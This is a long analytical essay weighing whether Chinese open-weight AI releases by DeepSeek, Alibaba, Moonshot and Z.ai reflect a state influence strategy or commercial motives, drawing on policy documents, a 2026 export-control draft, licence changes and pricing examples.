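# Are Chinese open-weight AI releases a state strategy for influence?

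## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

Anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight AI model without going through its developer. Most of the capable ones now come from China. Chinese open-weight releases drew worldwide attention in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released a reasoning model called R1 that could compete with the best American systems. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed and charge for access. Analysts disagree about why Chinese companies give theirs away. Some see a state strategy for gaining influence abroad. Others think the companies release their models because it is good for business, and that the government adopted the idea once it had worked.

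### What a release gives away

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Scientific American compares these billions or trillions of numbers to dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can produce humanlike text. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers, through an app or an API (a paid connection for other software), and receive answers but never the weights. An open-weight release puts the weights online, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately, or train it further and publish the result as a derivative model.

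Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) point out in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* that full open source is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, also requires the training code and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many people argue that developers should publish the data too. Few developers anywhere go that far. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) compared four leading Chinese model families and listed weights, architecture and code as open. Licences also differ. DeepSeek released R1 under the very permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 required attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Many people in the debate loosely call all of this "open source".

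Beijing's control over a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them, because nobody can recall copies that sit on other people's machines. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted in Gardels's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, contrasts this with Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. He says the White House temporarily cut off foreign access to it in 2026, and many governments started looking for models they could keep. Beijing can still hold back the next version, which matters to users who want updates, but the threat to withdraw a model already in use is much weaker than it would be with a closed service.

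Four developers come up throughout the debate. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which financed it. Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes GLM. It came out of Tsinghua University and has both technology companies and state entities as investors. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) named recent models from all four among the most capable open ones and cited a British government estimate that the leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

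### The case for a state strategy

Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing wants its AI to be the most widely used, whether or not it is the most powerful, and therefore favours systems that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export through diplomacy. *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), goes further and calls the open approach "a coherent doctrine". But people use the word "influence" to make three separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

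The most common argument for a state strategy is about soft power, a country's ability to get what it wants by attraction rather than force or payment. Owen Daniels of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has made this argument repeatedly. In Daniels, Repnikova and colleagues (2025), *China's Soft Power Tools and Whether They Work*, he described open releases as China's "overlooked soft power strategy" and thought China was intent on building its technology into the AI systems of developing countries. A RAND paper, Daniels and Dohmen (2026), *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, compares the American and Chinese governments' AI action plans and finds that both call for open models. This is good evidence that governments expect openness to bring influence, but weaker evidence that they cause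 the releases. OpenAI's release of an open model shortly after the American plan appeared, for example, does not show that the US government ordered it.

Ng argues that models can give a country soft power because their answers, for example about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, will reflect the values of the country they came from. But Ng credits the "brilliant move" to Chinese companies, which learn faster from one another when they publish. On this account, soft power is a result of the releases, and could be a very valuable one, but it was not anyone's reason for making them.

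Agathe Demarais made a second claim in Foreign Policy, warning that Chinese models may become global standards before Western governments notice and might then be hard to displace, even with better technology. "Standard" here means that developers have built software and skills around one family of models until it is hard to switch. USCC instead uses the word for Chinese training methods and designs that other labs have copied. Labs copy designs that work, and the French company Mistral was already using "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the model for each request, before DeepSeek published a particularly effective version. Kotasthane and colleagues think developer lock-in is still at an early stage, since a large number of derivative models does not prove that their makers would find it hard to switch.

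Open releases can also commoditize a rival's product, making it so cheap or interchangeable that it earns little profit. Companies undercut stronger competitors this way without being told to. An open model that is good enough for most commercial uses, even if it is worse than the best closed one, limits what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can charge, and so what they can spend on their next models. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) makes the harshest version of this claim. It estimates that American companies will spend roughly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and argues that Chinese open models undermine that investment by theft as well as by competition. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the milder point that America's bet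 on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. An earlier CSIS commentary, *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, treated start-up innovation as central to the race and proposed tax credits for American open-source investment.

Kotasthane and colleagues, at the Takshashila Institution in India, put commoditizing into a longer list of five explanations:

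- Training costs less in China, partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).
- Open models bring geopolitical prestige.
- They damage the American business model.
- State-steered savings and subsidies let China absorb the costs.
- Free models create demand for what China sells, from cloud computing to solar panels.

Only the prestige explanation depends on the government having aims abroad. The cost explanation looks weaker than it did. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $294,000 for R1, but the same document gives a figure of around $200 million for a frontier open-weight model in 2026.

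The Takshashila writers believe several of these forces operate together, and call the practice "overdetermined", meaning that it has more reasons behind it than it needs. They take this as a sign that it will last. It also makes motive harder to establish, because if a price war or a cloud business would be enough to produce a release, the release is not evidence of a diplomatic plan. The writers find no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and allow that Beijing may have amplified a trend it did not start.

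### The commercial account

Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, set out the rival explanation in *On China's open source AI trajectory* (Interconnects, 2025). He argues that AI was probably a fringe issue for the central government until DeepSeek's success. Companies chose openness because they were behind their American competitors and wanted to gain as much market share as they could, quickly. Openness helped because many businesses prefer to start with a model they can run themselves, a preference Lambert suspects is stronger in countries that spend less on technology services. When Beijing did turn to AI, it adopted a strategy that was already successful and had users around the world.

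Lambert is reconstructing events as an informed outsider, and he hedges the key points with "likely". "Fringe" may be too strong, because China has had a national AI plan since 2017 and that plan already favoured open source. But the account depends only on the narrower claim that no one in government was telling companies to publish weights.

Lambert (2026) has since argued in *How open model ecosystems compound* that most of the computing power behind a leading model goes into research rather than the final training run, so labs that all publish can save one another some of the expense. That explains why a company would want its competitors to be open, but not quite why it publishes its own model when it could read everyone else's and keep its own closed. To explain that, one also needs the other benefits for start-ups that Webster (2026) lists in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*: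 attention, investment, talent and perhaps a path to revenue.

Webster also mentions that start-ups with few chips struggle to serve users and train their next model at the same time, so it helps if others do the serving. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this as the main driver because Alibaba has the most computing power in China and also publishes the most models. Their objection counts against scarcity as a general explanation, but it applies less to Moonshot and Z.ai, which have no cloud business of their own.

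In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert told Shao that he visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026 and came away with the impression that they were ordinary businesses, each specialising where it was strong. He also said that the companies are keen to win over Western audiences and that communications staff sat in on the meetings. If the researchers had received government instructions, they would have been unlikely to mention them in that setting.

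### Four questions in one

The two camps often answer different questions, because "Is it a state strategy?" combines at least four: who started the releases, who supports them, who could stop them, and who gains from them.

The evidence suggests that the companies, rather than the state, started the releases, most clearly in DeepSeek's case. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that it gained political recognition only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention, when Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium. Z.ai is a less clear case because it has received state investment.

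*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes official backing for open weights as a deliberate response to constraints such as China's shortage of computing power. But backing such as a supportive speech is compatible with both state direction, in which the government causes releases that companies would not otherwise make, and state endorsement, in which it praises, supports or uses releases that companies chose to make.

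Beijing could certainly stop the releases. Webster has no doubt of it, and events in October 2026 support him. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, and that within days an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another start-up, MiniMax, had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is letting the releases continue while making clear that it can stop them. But any government with export controls can block products it never asked anyone to make, and Beijing's permission to release models is weak evidence that it ordered their release.

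China's gains from open-weight releases also don't prove that China planned those gains. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese labs built their first models on Llama, whose weights Meta had published. This helped develop the domestic AI industry that the Chinese state wanted, although the state had no part in Meta's release. When a Chinese company's release benefits the state, that benefit alone doesn't show that the state directed the release either, although the state does have the means to direct a Chinese company.

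### Three tests

Gains and speeches fit both explanations, but timing can distinguish them. If Beijing directed the releases, there should be earlier instructions specific enough to cover model weights. General praise for open source is too vague. The 2017 plan mentions open source, but Webster points out that its drafters could not have known that large language models were coming. Timing is of little use after early 2025, once companies were publishing and officials were applauding at the same time. Lambert writes of Beijing, "Holding a position is still a decision," and the releases could look the same from outside even if the people deciding on them had changed.

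State funding is stronger evidence of a state strategy when companies must publish their models' weights to receive it. A company that kept publishing at a loss only the state could cover would also be evidence of one. Provincial governments in China offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50 percent of the cloud computing cost of training a model. If a company can spend a voucher equally well on a closed model, the subsidy helps explain why the model exists but not why its weights are public. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the state had mostly supported open-weight developers through a favourable environment rather than direct subsidies, but that some local governments were starting to offer funds specifically to projects that engage with open-source communities. The answer may therefore differ between 2024 and 2026.

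The most informative test, and the hardest to meet, is what happens when the interests of company and state diverge. When publishing a model suits both, outsiders can't tell whose interest decided it. Alibaba provided some limited evidence in 2026, when it made the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 available only through its API. Webster thinks the most likely reason was commercial, since Alibaba has the servers to sell access and wants customers for its other cloud services. A company under firm orders to publish should have found it difficult to withhold that model. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing its top models, while seeking a share of revenue from outside firms that run them. This is a single case, and it doesn't rule out less overt pressure, including on the decision to resume publishing. If a company wanted to sell access to a model but published it because officials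 insisted, that would be clear evidence of state direction.

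## What Chinese government documents and decisions show

Chinese officials were encouraging open source years before there were large language models to publish. USCC traces the policy to the national AI plan of 2017, which promoted open-source platforms and closer ties between universities and industry. At the time, the examples to follow were free software libraries from Google and Facebook, and Chinese companies launched similar projects, such as Baidu's Apollo for self-driving cars. Open source also appears in the five-year plan of 2021, the "AI+" plan of August 2025 and the draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which starts in 2026.

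### What officials meant by "open source"

Webster traces "open source and openness", the phrase Xi Jinping used in July 2026, to the 2017 plan, which came out only days after the Google paper that led to large language models. In 2017 the phrase referred to open-source software and to sharing technical advances across sectors, but it now also covers model weights.

The "AI+" plan is closer to the subject, but it appeared seven months after DeepSeek released R1. USCC says the plan is organised mainly around widespread adoption, with targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. Cheung and Wang also quote a passage from it on "helping Global South countries strengthen their AI capabilities", and China's Global AI Governance Initiative made a similar promise in 2023. Cheap models that anyone can adapt would help with both aims. But a government can pursue adoption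 at home without asking companies to give their models to foreigners, and it can help poorer countries through discounted access to closed models.

Analysts disagree about whether the 15th Five-Year Plan deals with open AI. USCC counts the draft as a continuation of the policy. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, a newsletter analysis from spring 2026, quotes a line from the outline approved in March that calls for building up open-source systems, but notes that the line is unrelated to AI. By then "open source" had also become a political metaphor. Zheng Yongnian, a dean at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, described Chinese modernisation itself as "open-source" in the People's Daily. Counting mentions of the term in official texts will therefore overestimate how much policy there is on model weights.

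Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 carries more weight, because of who gave it and because "open source" was by then generally understood to include weights. Xi said China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and some observers concluded that Beijing had strengthened its commitment to open models. Webster concludes instead that the government embraces open models but has not decided how to balance them against control. The first of Xi's four "views" on international AI development was about openness, but the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and the speech closed with a call for better measures against loss of control. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and China's regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving them equal emphasis. The export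 rules that the government proposed three months after the speech fit Webster's reading well.

### The evidence for intent

Cheung and Wang make the best-documented case that Beijing knows what it is doing. Writing in August 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, they call its support for open weights "a calculated strategy" and list several things the Chinese state gets from it:

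- Outside developers improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of the computing power of the United States.
- Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights they have. By Liang's account, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.
- Washington has no legal tool for stopping the spread of published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of advanced closed models and left published ones alone, and the US government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.
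- Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off.

These are good reasons for a government to like open weights, but most are weaker reasons to publish them worldwide, because a Chinese ministry or chipmaker could get the weights from a Chinese developer under a private agreement. Only the first and third reasons depend on foreigners having the weights. Cheung and Wang also accept that companies had motives of their own "even without a push from Beijing", so the "strategy" they describe is mainly one of support.

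The clearest sign of foreign-policy intent is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed up to as founding members at the Shanghai conference. It is based in Shanghai, and its stated purpose is to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries. China's main planning agency issued an eight-point action plan to go with it. Cheung and Wang compare the organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to lend for development before anyone else made a comparable offer. The new organization mainly offers access to models, which members could already download. It is strong evidence that Beijing wants diplomatic credit for Chinese AI, but it came a year and a half after R1, so it shows the state making use of releases that were already happening.

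The most explicit statement of the influence theory comes from a university. In a June 2026 journal article quoted by Cheung and Wang, law professor Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei describe open weights as a "digital public good". They argue that countries that adopt the models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules on their own.

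Someone who suspects a state plan could read this almost as an admission of one, but Zhang teaches at Southwest University of Political Science and Law and doesn't speak for the government. The article shows that the idea is circulating among Chinese legal scholars and that a Chinese journal was willing to publish it. It doesn't show that officials share the idea, and it appeared far too late to explain why DeepSeek released R1. Chinese scholars also disagree with one another. Huang Li, whose research is supported by a major state social-science fund, wants a list of models that developers may not open, such as any whose weights could help someone make biological weapons. Zhang and others favour stricter rules for riskier models.

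A scholar's proposal is better evidence of government thinking when an official text later resembles it. In May 2026 Chen Bing of Nankai University told a roundtable at the Supreme People's Court that basic open models should need only a filing. Under this proposal, frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and the most sensitive would in principle stay closed. The Commerce Ministry's October draft has a similar structure. By contrast, Cheung and Wang cite no official text that adopts "using technology to carry rules".

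### What the public money bought

USCC gives the fullest account of state support. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, although data centres there were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. The governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. Public money also subsidises API access to models and pays for licences to trained ones. Only the local open-source funds specifically favour open models, since the other measures, including cloud computing vouchers, can help closed models just as much.

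USCC then observes that state support "corresponds" with a rapid rise in open models. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, it counts 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025. The growth is real, but it is weak evidence that state support was the cause. These are running totals, which can only go up, and China started from a low base. Over the same period the American total rose from 213 to 622, so the United States added about 409 open models and China about 305. The releases of ChatGPT and Meta's open Llama models in those years may also have contributed to China's growth. In China, open models already outnumbered closed ones in 2023, two years before the "AI+" plan. Showing that subsidies made a difference would require comparing companies that received money for publishing models with similar companies that didn't.

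The totals also depend heavily on what counts as a model. In July 2025 China's State Council Information Office put the number of Chinese open releases at 1,509, several times Epoch AI's figure. USCC warns that some trackers count every fine-tuned variant separately, which inflates China's total because its developers have adapted many Western models.

ChinaTalk says officials began writing "open source" into policy documents after the companies seemed to have found a way to catch up, but that funding for open development "hasn't materialized". The state has put hundreds of billions into chip hardware and has only begun to support AI labs. ChinaTalk says it would be "very surprised" if Beijing spent the billions needed to keep open development going.

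The two accounts are largely compatible because they cover different kinds of support. USCC mostly describes cheap electricity, local grants and help for users, while ChinaTalk looks at who pays to train the next large model. Support can be widespread and still fall far short of that cost. ChinaTalk expected the shortage of money to push the leading labs towards closed models. That prediction was at least premature, since DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out with open weights later in 2026. But if ChinaTalk was right about the funding, companies released those models without the large state subsidy that a directed programme would probably have required.

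USCC uses the heading "State-Directed Open AI", but its introduction leaves undecided whether the Chinese chose openness out of "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity". A country short of advanced chips might favour open models even if it had no interest in influence abroad.

### From tolerating releases to licensing them

By mid-2026 the question for Beijing was whether to keep allowing the most capable releases, and Webster considers why it had not yet stopped any. Officials probably don't fear that dissidents will use open models against the Party, because they already watch the domestic internet closely. Cyberattacks worry them more, but American and British government testers rated the offensive skills of recent Chinese models well below those of the best American ones. A model that helped someone make a biological or chemical weapon could lead officials to reconsider,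 though they might require safeguards instead of banning releases. And because Chinese developers are some months behind, officials may expect the Americans to encounter new dangers first. Webster expects them to restrict releases only when risks they can't reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

On 7 July Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on advanced models, both open and closed. The ideas included simple licences for weaker models and much closer monitoring of stronger ones, according to a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2026). RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) adds that officials had not settled the scope. They had also raised the possibility of limiting funding for AI start-ups and of treating leaks of model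 technology as a national security offence.

The industry's reported response to export controls the government was considering is useful evidence about motive. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes industry participants warning regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and limit adoption abroad. If the state had been pushing reluctant companies to share their models, the companies would probably have welcomed a reason to stop. The report is second-hand, and it concerns 2026, when companies already had foreign users to lose, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence that the government and the industry wanted different things.

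The restrictions had not yet come when Moonshot put the full weights of Kimi K3 online on 27 July, a day early. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, had written that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the detailed thresholds. A large model would need an export licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

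- Its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which roughly means 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit. The ranking condition could cover much smaller models, and it applies to the kind of release that attracts attention abroad. The ministries would ban some exports outright, including AI that generates malicious code and models trained on what China classes as "core data" and offered as a service. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover high-performance agents built mainly for sensitive settings such as defence.

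For open weights, the exceptions matter more than the thresholds. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives a ministry spokesperson's explanation of them. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers falls outside the controls, so the published weights of Kimi K3 should be exempt. A successor of the same size would need a licence, but the spokesperson promised automatic licensing for open-source releases, so companies could usually export as soon as they had filed. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the draft.

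| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the model export controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Licence, close to automatic |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, can be automatic |
| Full installation on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

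A developer would find it easier to publish a powerful model to everyone than to install it privately for one foreign bank, even though the bank could download the public copy. Keeping the technology in China therefore can't be the ministries' only aim. They evidently want open releases to continue, and the spokesperson cited support for an open-source "ecosystem" as a reason for the exceptions. That is the most specific official backing for open weights in any of these documents. The spokesperson also promised extra help with exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which ties the licensing system directly to Beijing's diplomacy.

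Yet the draft gives companies no reason to choose open weights over an API. Selling access from servers in China needs no export licence, so a company could close its best model and face less paperwork. A government directing companies to publish their weights would be unlikely to make the closed option the easiest. Wallstreetcn also quotes the ministry as saying that it had listened to the main companies beforehand, which may explain why the rules are so convenient for them.

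Since 16 October, MOFCOM has required companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology or license it for use abroad. They must state the recipient, country, intended use and estimated value. The form suits a sale to a known buyer better than a public download, which has no particular recipient. Even so, Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered several models for open release and overseas licensing, including some it had not yet released. The ministry therefore learns of some releases before the public does.

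Registration is not a licence, and it is not yet clear how automatically the ministry will grant "automatic" licences in practice. Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's website as of 28 October. The public comment period ended on 15 November, and it is unconfirmed whether the ministries have changed the draft since. Companies must keep registering until the final catalogue takes effect.

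## What the companies say, earn and release

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained the company's openness well before R1 made it famous. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an essay written soon after R1 came out, draws on two of his interviews. In 2023 Liang said there was no commercial reason for the research DeepSeek wanted to do. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet Waves that the company lost nothing by publishing, because a lead protected by secrecy wouldn't last and the real asset was the team. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", saying that engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work and that a company earns respect by letting them publish. He also wanted China to contribute to the technology after decades of relying on other people's inventions.

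There is some patriotism in the DeepSeek founder's reasons for releasing its models openly, but that doesn't show that the government told him to do it. His reasons aren't much of a business plan either, so the commercial explanation fits DeepSeek rather badly, even though it set off the wave of open releases. DeepSeek could afford this approach because a hedge fund was paying for it.

Z.ai gave commercial reasons for opening its models. Li Zixuan, its head of product strategy, told ChinaTalk in November 2025 that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024 and that its leadership changed course because of R1. Cheung and Wang quote him explaining that a company can become famous by publishing a model and still earn money through its API, but that it has to "expand the cake first" and take its bite afterwards. Li also said that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market,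 because "people just don't accept your API".

Such statements are weak evidence on their own. An executive with instructions from Beijing would be unlikely to disclose them, as would the researchers Lambert met. Li was speaking to an American newsletter ten months after the US Commerce Department had put Z.ai on a trade blacklist, so he had good reason to sound like an ordinary businessman. In People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, talks about Chinese models becoming benchmarks for developers worldwide, a message that suits an official newspaper.

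Liang's interviews deserve somewhat more weight because he gave them in Chinese, to a business outlet, before the US government was paying attention. Li's account of the timing matches *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), a report by Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models. The report describes Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax all changing course within months of R1, but it can't confirm Li's explanation of why they did so.

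### How giving models away can pay

Alibaba has the simplest commercial case for releasing open models, because businesses that build on Qwen need servers to run it and Alibaba rents out servers. According to ChinaTalk, the company gives Qwen away and makes its money from API access, cloud services and computing infrastructure. Hugging Face says Alibaba has been designing its models, chips and cloud platform to work together, which makes the paid products convenient for customers who come for the free model.

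Start-ups have no such side business, and the first benefit they get from releasing open weights is attention. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and did so poorly that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected, a technology newsletter (unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects). Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers began using its open models. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was on the front page of the New York Times.

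Attention seems to help with investors too. At the end of 2025, Z.ai and MiniMax each released their most advanced open model to date and soon afterwards announced plans to go public. Moonshot raised about $500 million by the end of 2025 and more than $2 billion in May 2026. Investors may have just liked the models and might have paid as much for good closed ones, though a closed model Moonshot had tried earlier flopped.

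Chips are the other constraint. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that Moonshot's API capacity quickly ran short after it released Kimi K2.5 early in the year. Some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars in advance for a place in the queue. When K3 came out in July, Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups. Another host can then serve the customers Moonshot can't, but Moonshot doesn't get their money.

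A company can also release open models to hurt its rivals. Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, calls open source a time-tested way for a company that is behind to catch up and wear down the leader's advantage. He gives this as the main reason Meta published Llama in 2023. Meta makes its money from advertising and had no model access to sell, so a free model that was nearly good enough could hurt OpenAI's sales without hurting Meta's own. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to release Llama without anyone telling it to. The strategy may last only as long as it suits the company. USCC cites reports from mid to late 2025 that Meta might keep its next flagship model closed.

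Alibaba, like Meta, has other products that benefit when models become cheap. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek doesn't, because it makes only AI models. The same goes for Moonshot and Z.ai, so all three companies lower the price of their own product when they push down the price of AI.

### A worked example

USCC gives January 2026 prices for two models that both scored 47 on a capability index from the research firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20. At those prices, a customer using 10 billion tokens a month would pay $48,100 for GPT-5.2 or $12,000 for Kimi.

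| What the customer does | Customer pays | OpenAI receives | Moonshot receives | Another host receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses GPT-5.2 through OpenAI | $48,100 | $48,100 | $0 | $0 |
| Uses Kimi through Moonshot's API | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Uses Kimi through another host at the same price | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $12,000 |
| The same, if the host owes Moonshot 30 percent | $12,000 | $0 | $3,600 | $8,400 |

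If the customer leaves, OpenAI loses $48,100 in monthly revenue but saves the cost of running the model. If it keeps the customer by matching Kimi's price, it gives up $36,100 a month and still has to pay to run the model. The customer keeps most of the money OpenAI loses, so that money doesn't go to China.

The figures are rough. They combine the prices of input and output text at a fixed ratio, so a customer with a different mix would pay a different amount. Two models with equal index scores may not be equally good at a particular job, and the saving would shrink if Kimi needed more tokens to finish the same task. Low prices also have domestic causes. USCC notes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software.

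Moonshot may earn nothing, because other companies can host the weights and sell access to them, even without charging less. On the day Moonshot published K3, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven companies offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026), an investor puts the annualised revenue of Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs Chinese open models for large businesses, at more than $1 billion. Moonshot's had only just passed $100 million in March. The comparison is loose, because the investor's figure is from October and doesn't separate out the Chinese models, but hosting other companies' models can evidently be a good business.

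The companies minded a foreign host keeping the whole $12,000, and during 2026 they rewrote their licences. This helps tell the two explanations apart, because a government that mainly wanted to weaken American AI companies, or to spread Chinese models as widely as possible, would have little reason to mind.

### Charging for open weights

MiniMax appears to have been among the first. According to besthub.dev, a site for programmers and not a strong source, the licence for MiniMax's M2.7 model restricted commercial use but left personal projects, self-hosted coding and academic research free. The site says MiniMax did this because Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance's cloud arm had begun selling cheap coding subscriptions that ran on other companies' open models, which ruined the plan of publishing a model and then earning money from its API. If that is right, the competitors that worried MiniMax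 were Chinese.

Moonshot's K3 licence is stricter than its K2 licence, which required only a credit on very large products. Any business that sells access to models and has group revenue above $20 million over twelve months must now sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform exceeds it. The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, a Reuters report from August 2026, describes early-stage talks in which Moonshot asked the three American cloud companies for up to 30 percent of what they earn from K3. Customers can still run K3 privately for free, but few will because the model is so large, and this makes it worthwhile for Moonshot to charge the hosts.

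Alibaba did much the same. According to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an analysis from Tencent's technology news desk (腾讯科技), many of its Qwen3 models had carried the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but Qwen3.8 has a custom one. Under the new licence, companies that sell access to models or AI work assistants need Alibaba's permission once their group revenue passes $50 million over twelve months.

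These terms work against Chinese influence. They give hosts a reason to promote some other model, and Interconnected points out that Washington can block a contract with Moonshot much more easily than a download. Moonshot accepted both drawbacks for revenue. A company whose purpose was to spread Chinese technology abroad seems unlikely to do that, though Moonshot may have had little choice if it wanted to pay for its next model.

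### Closed in spring, open by summer

The companies' decisions about what to release are better evidence than their statements about them. In spring 2026 several were moving away from open releases. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, and Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk forecast that Chinese labs would move to closed models because they were short of both private and state money. Gulf investors, for instance, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTalk expected the remaining open models to be mainly smaller or second-rate ones, useful for publicity.

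Alibaba had apparently been arguing for months about whether to release model weights in full. According to a January 2026 Chinese press report cited by Cheung and Wang, the technical team wanted full release, while management cared more about API revenue. The disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. In this second-hand account, the dispute was between engineers and managers, and the state wasn't a party to it.

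Then the biggest models came out with open weights after all:

- Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later.
- Alibaba began selling Qwen3.8 through its API on 3 August. 祝 (2026), in *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源*, reported a promise to publish the weights the following week.
- Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and made the weights available two weeks later, by the US standards agency's account in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

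Alibaba released the Qwen3.8 weights on 13 August, as promised, and anyone can download them from Qwen's page on Hugging Face. The public version has fewer features than the one Alibaba sells. It handles only text, always reasons at length before answering, and accepts about 262,000 tokens at a time unless the user extends the limit. The paid version also reads images, can answer without the long reasoning, includes built-in tools and accepts a million tokens by default. Moonshot has also kept releasing weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported another flagship release in early November, about three weeks after the government proposed its new export rules.

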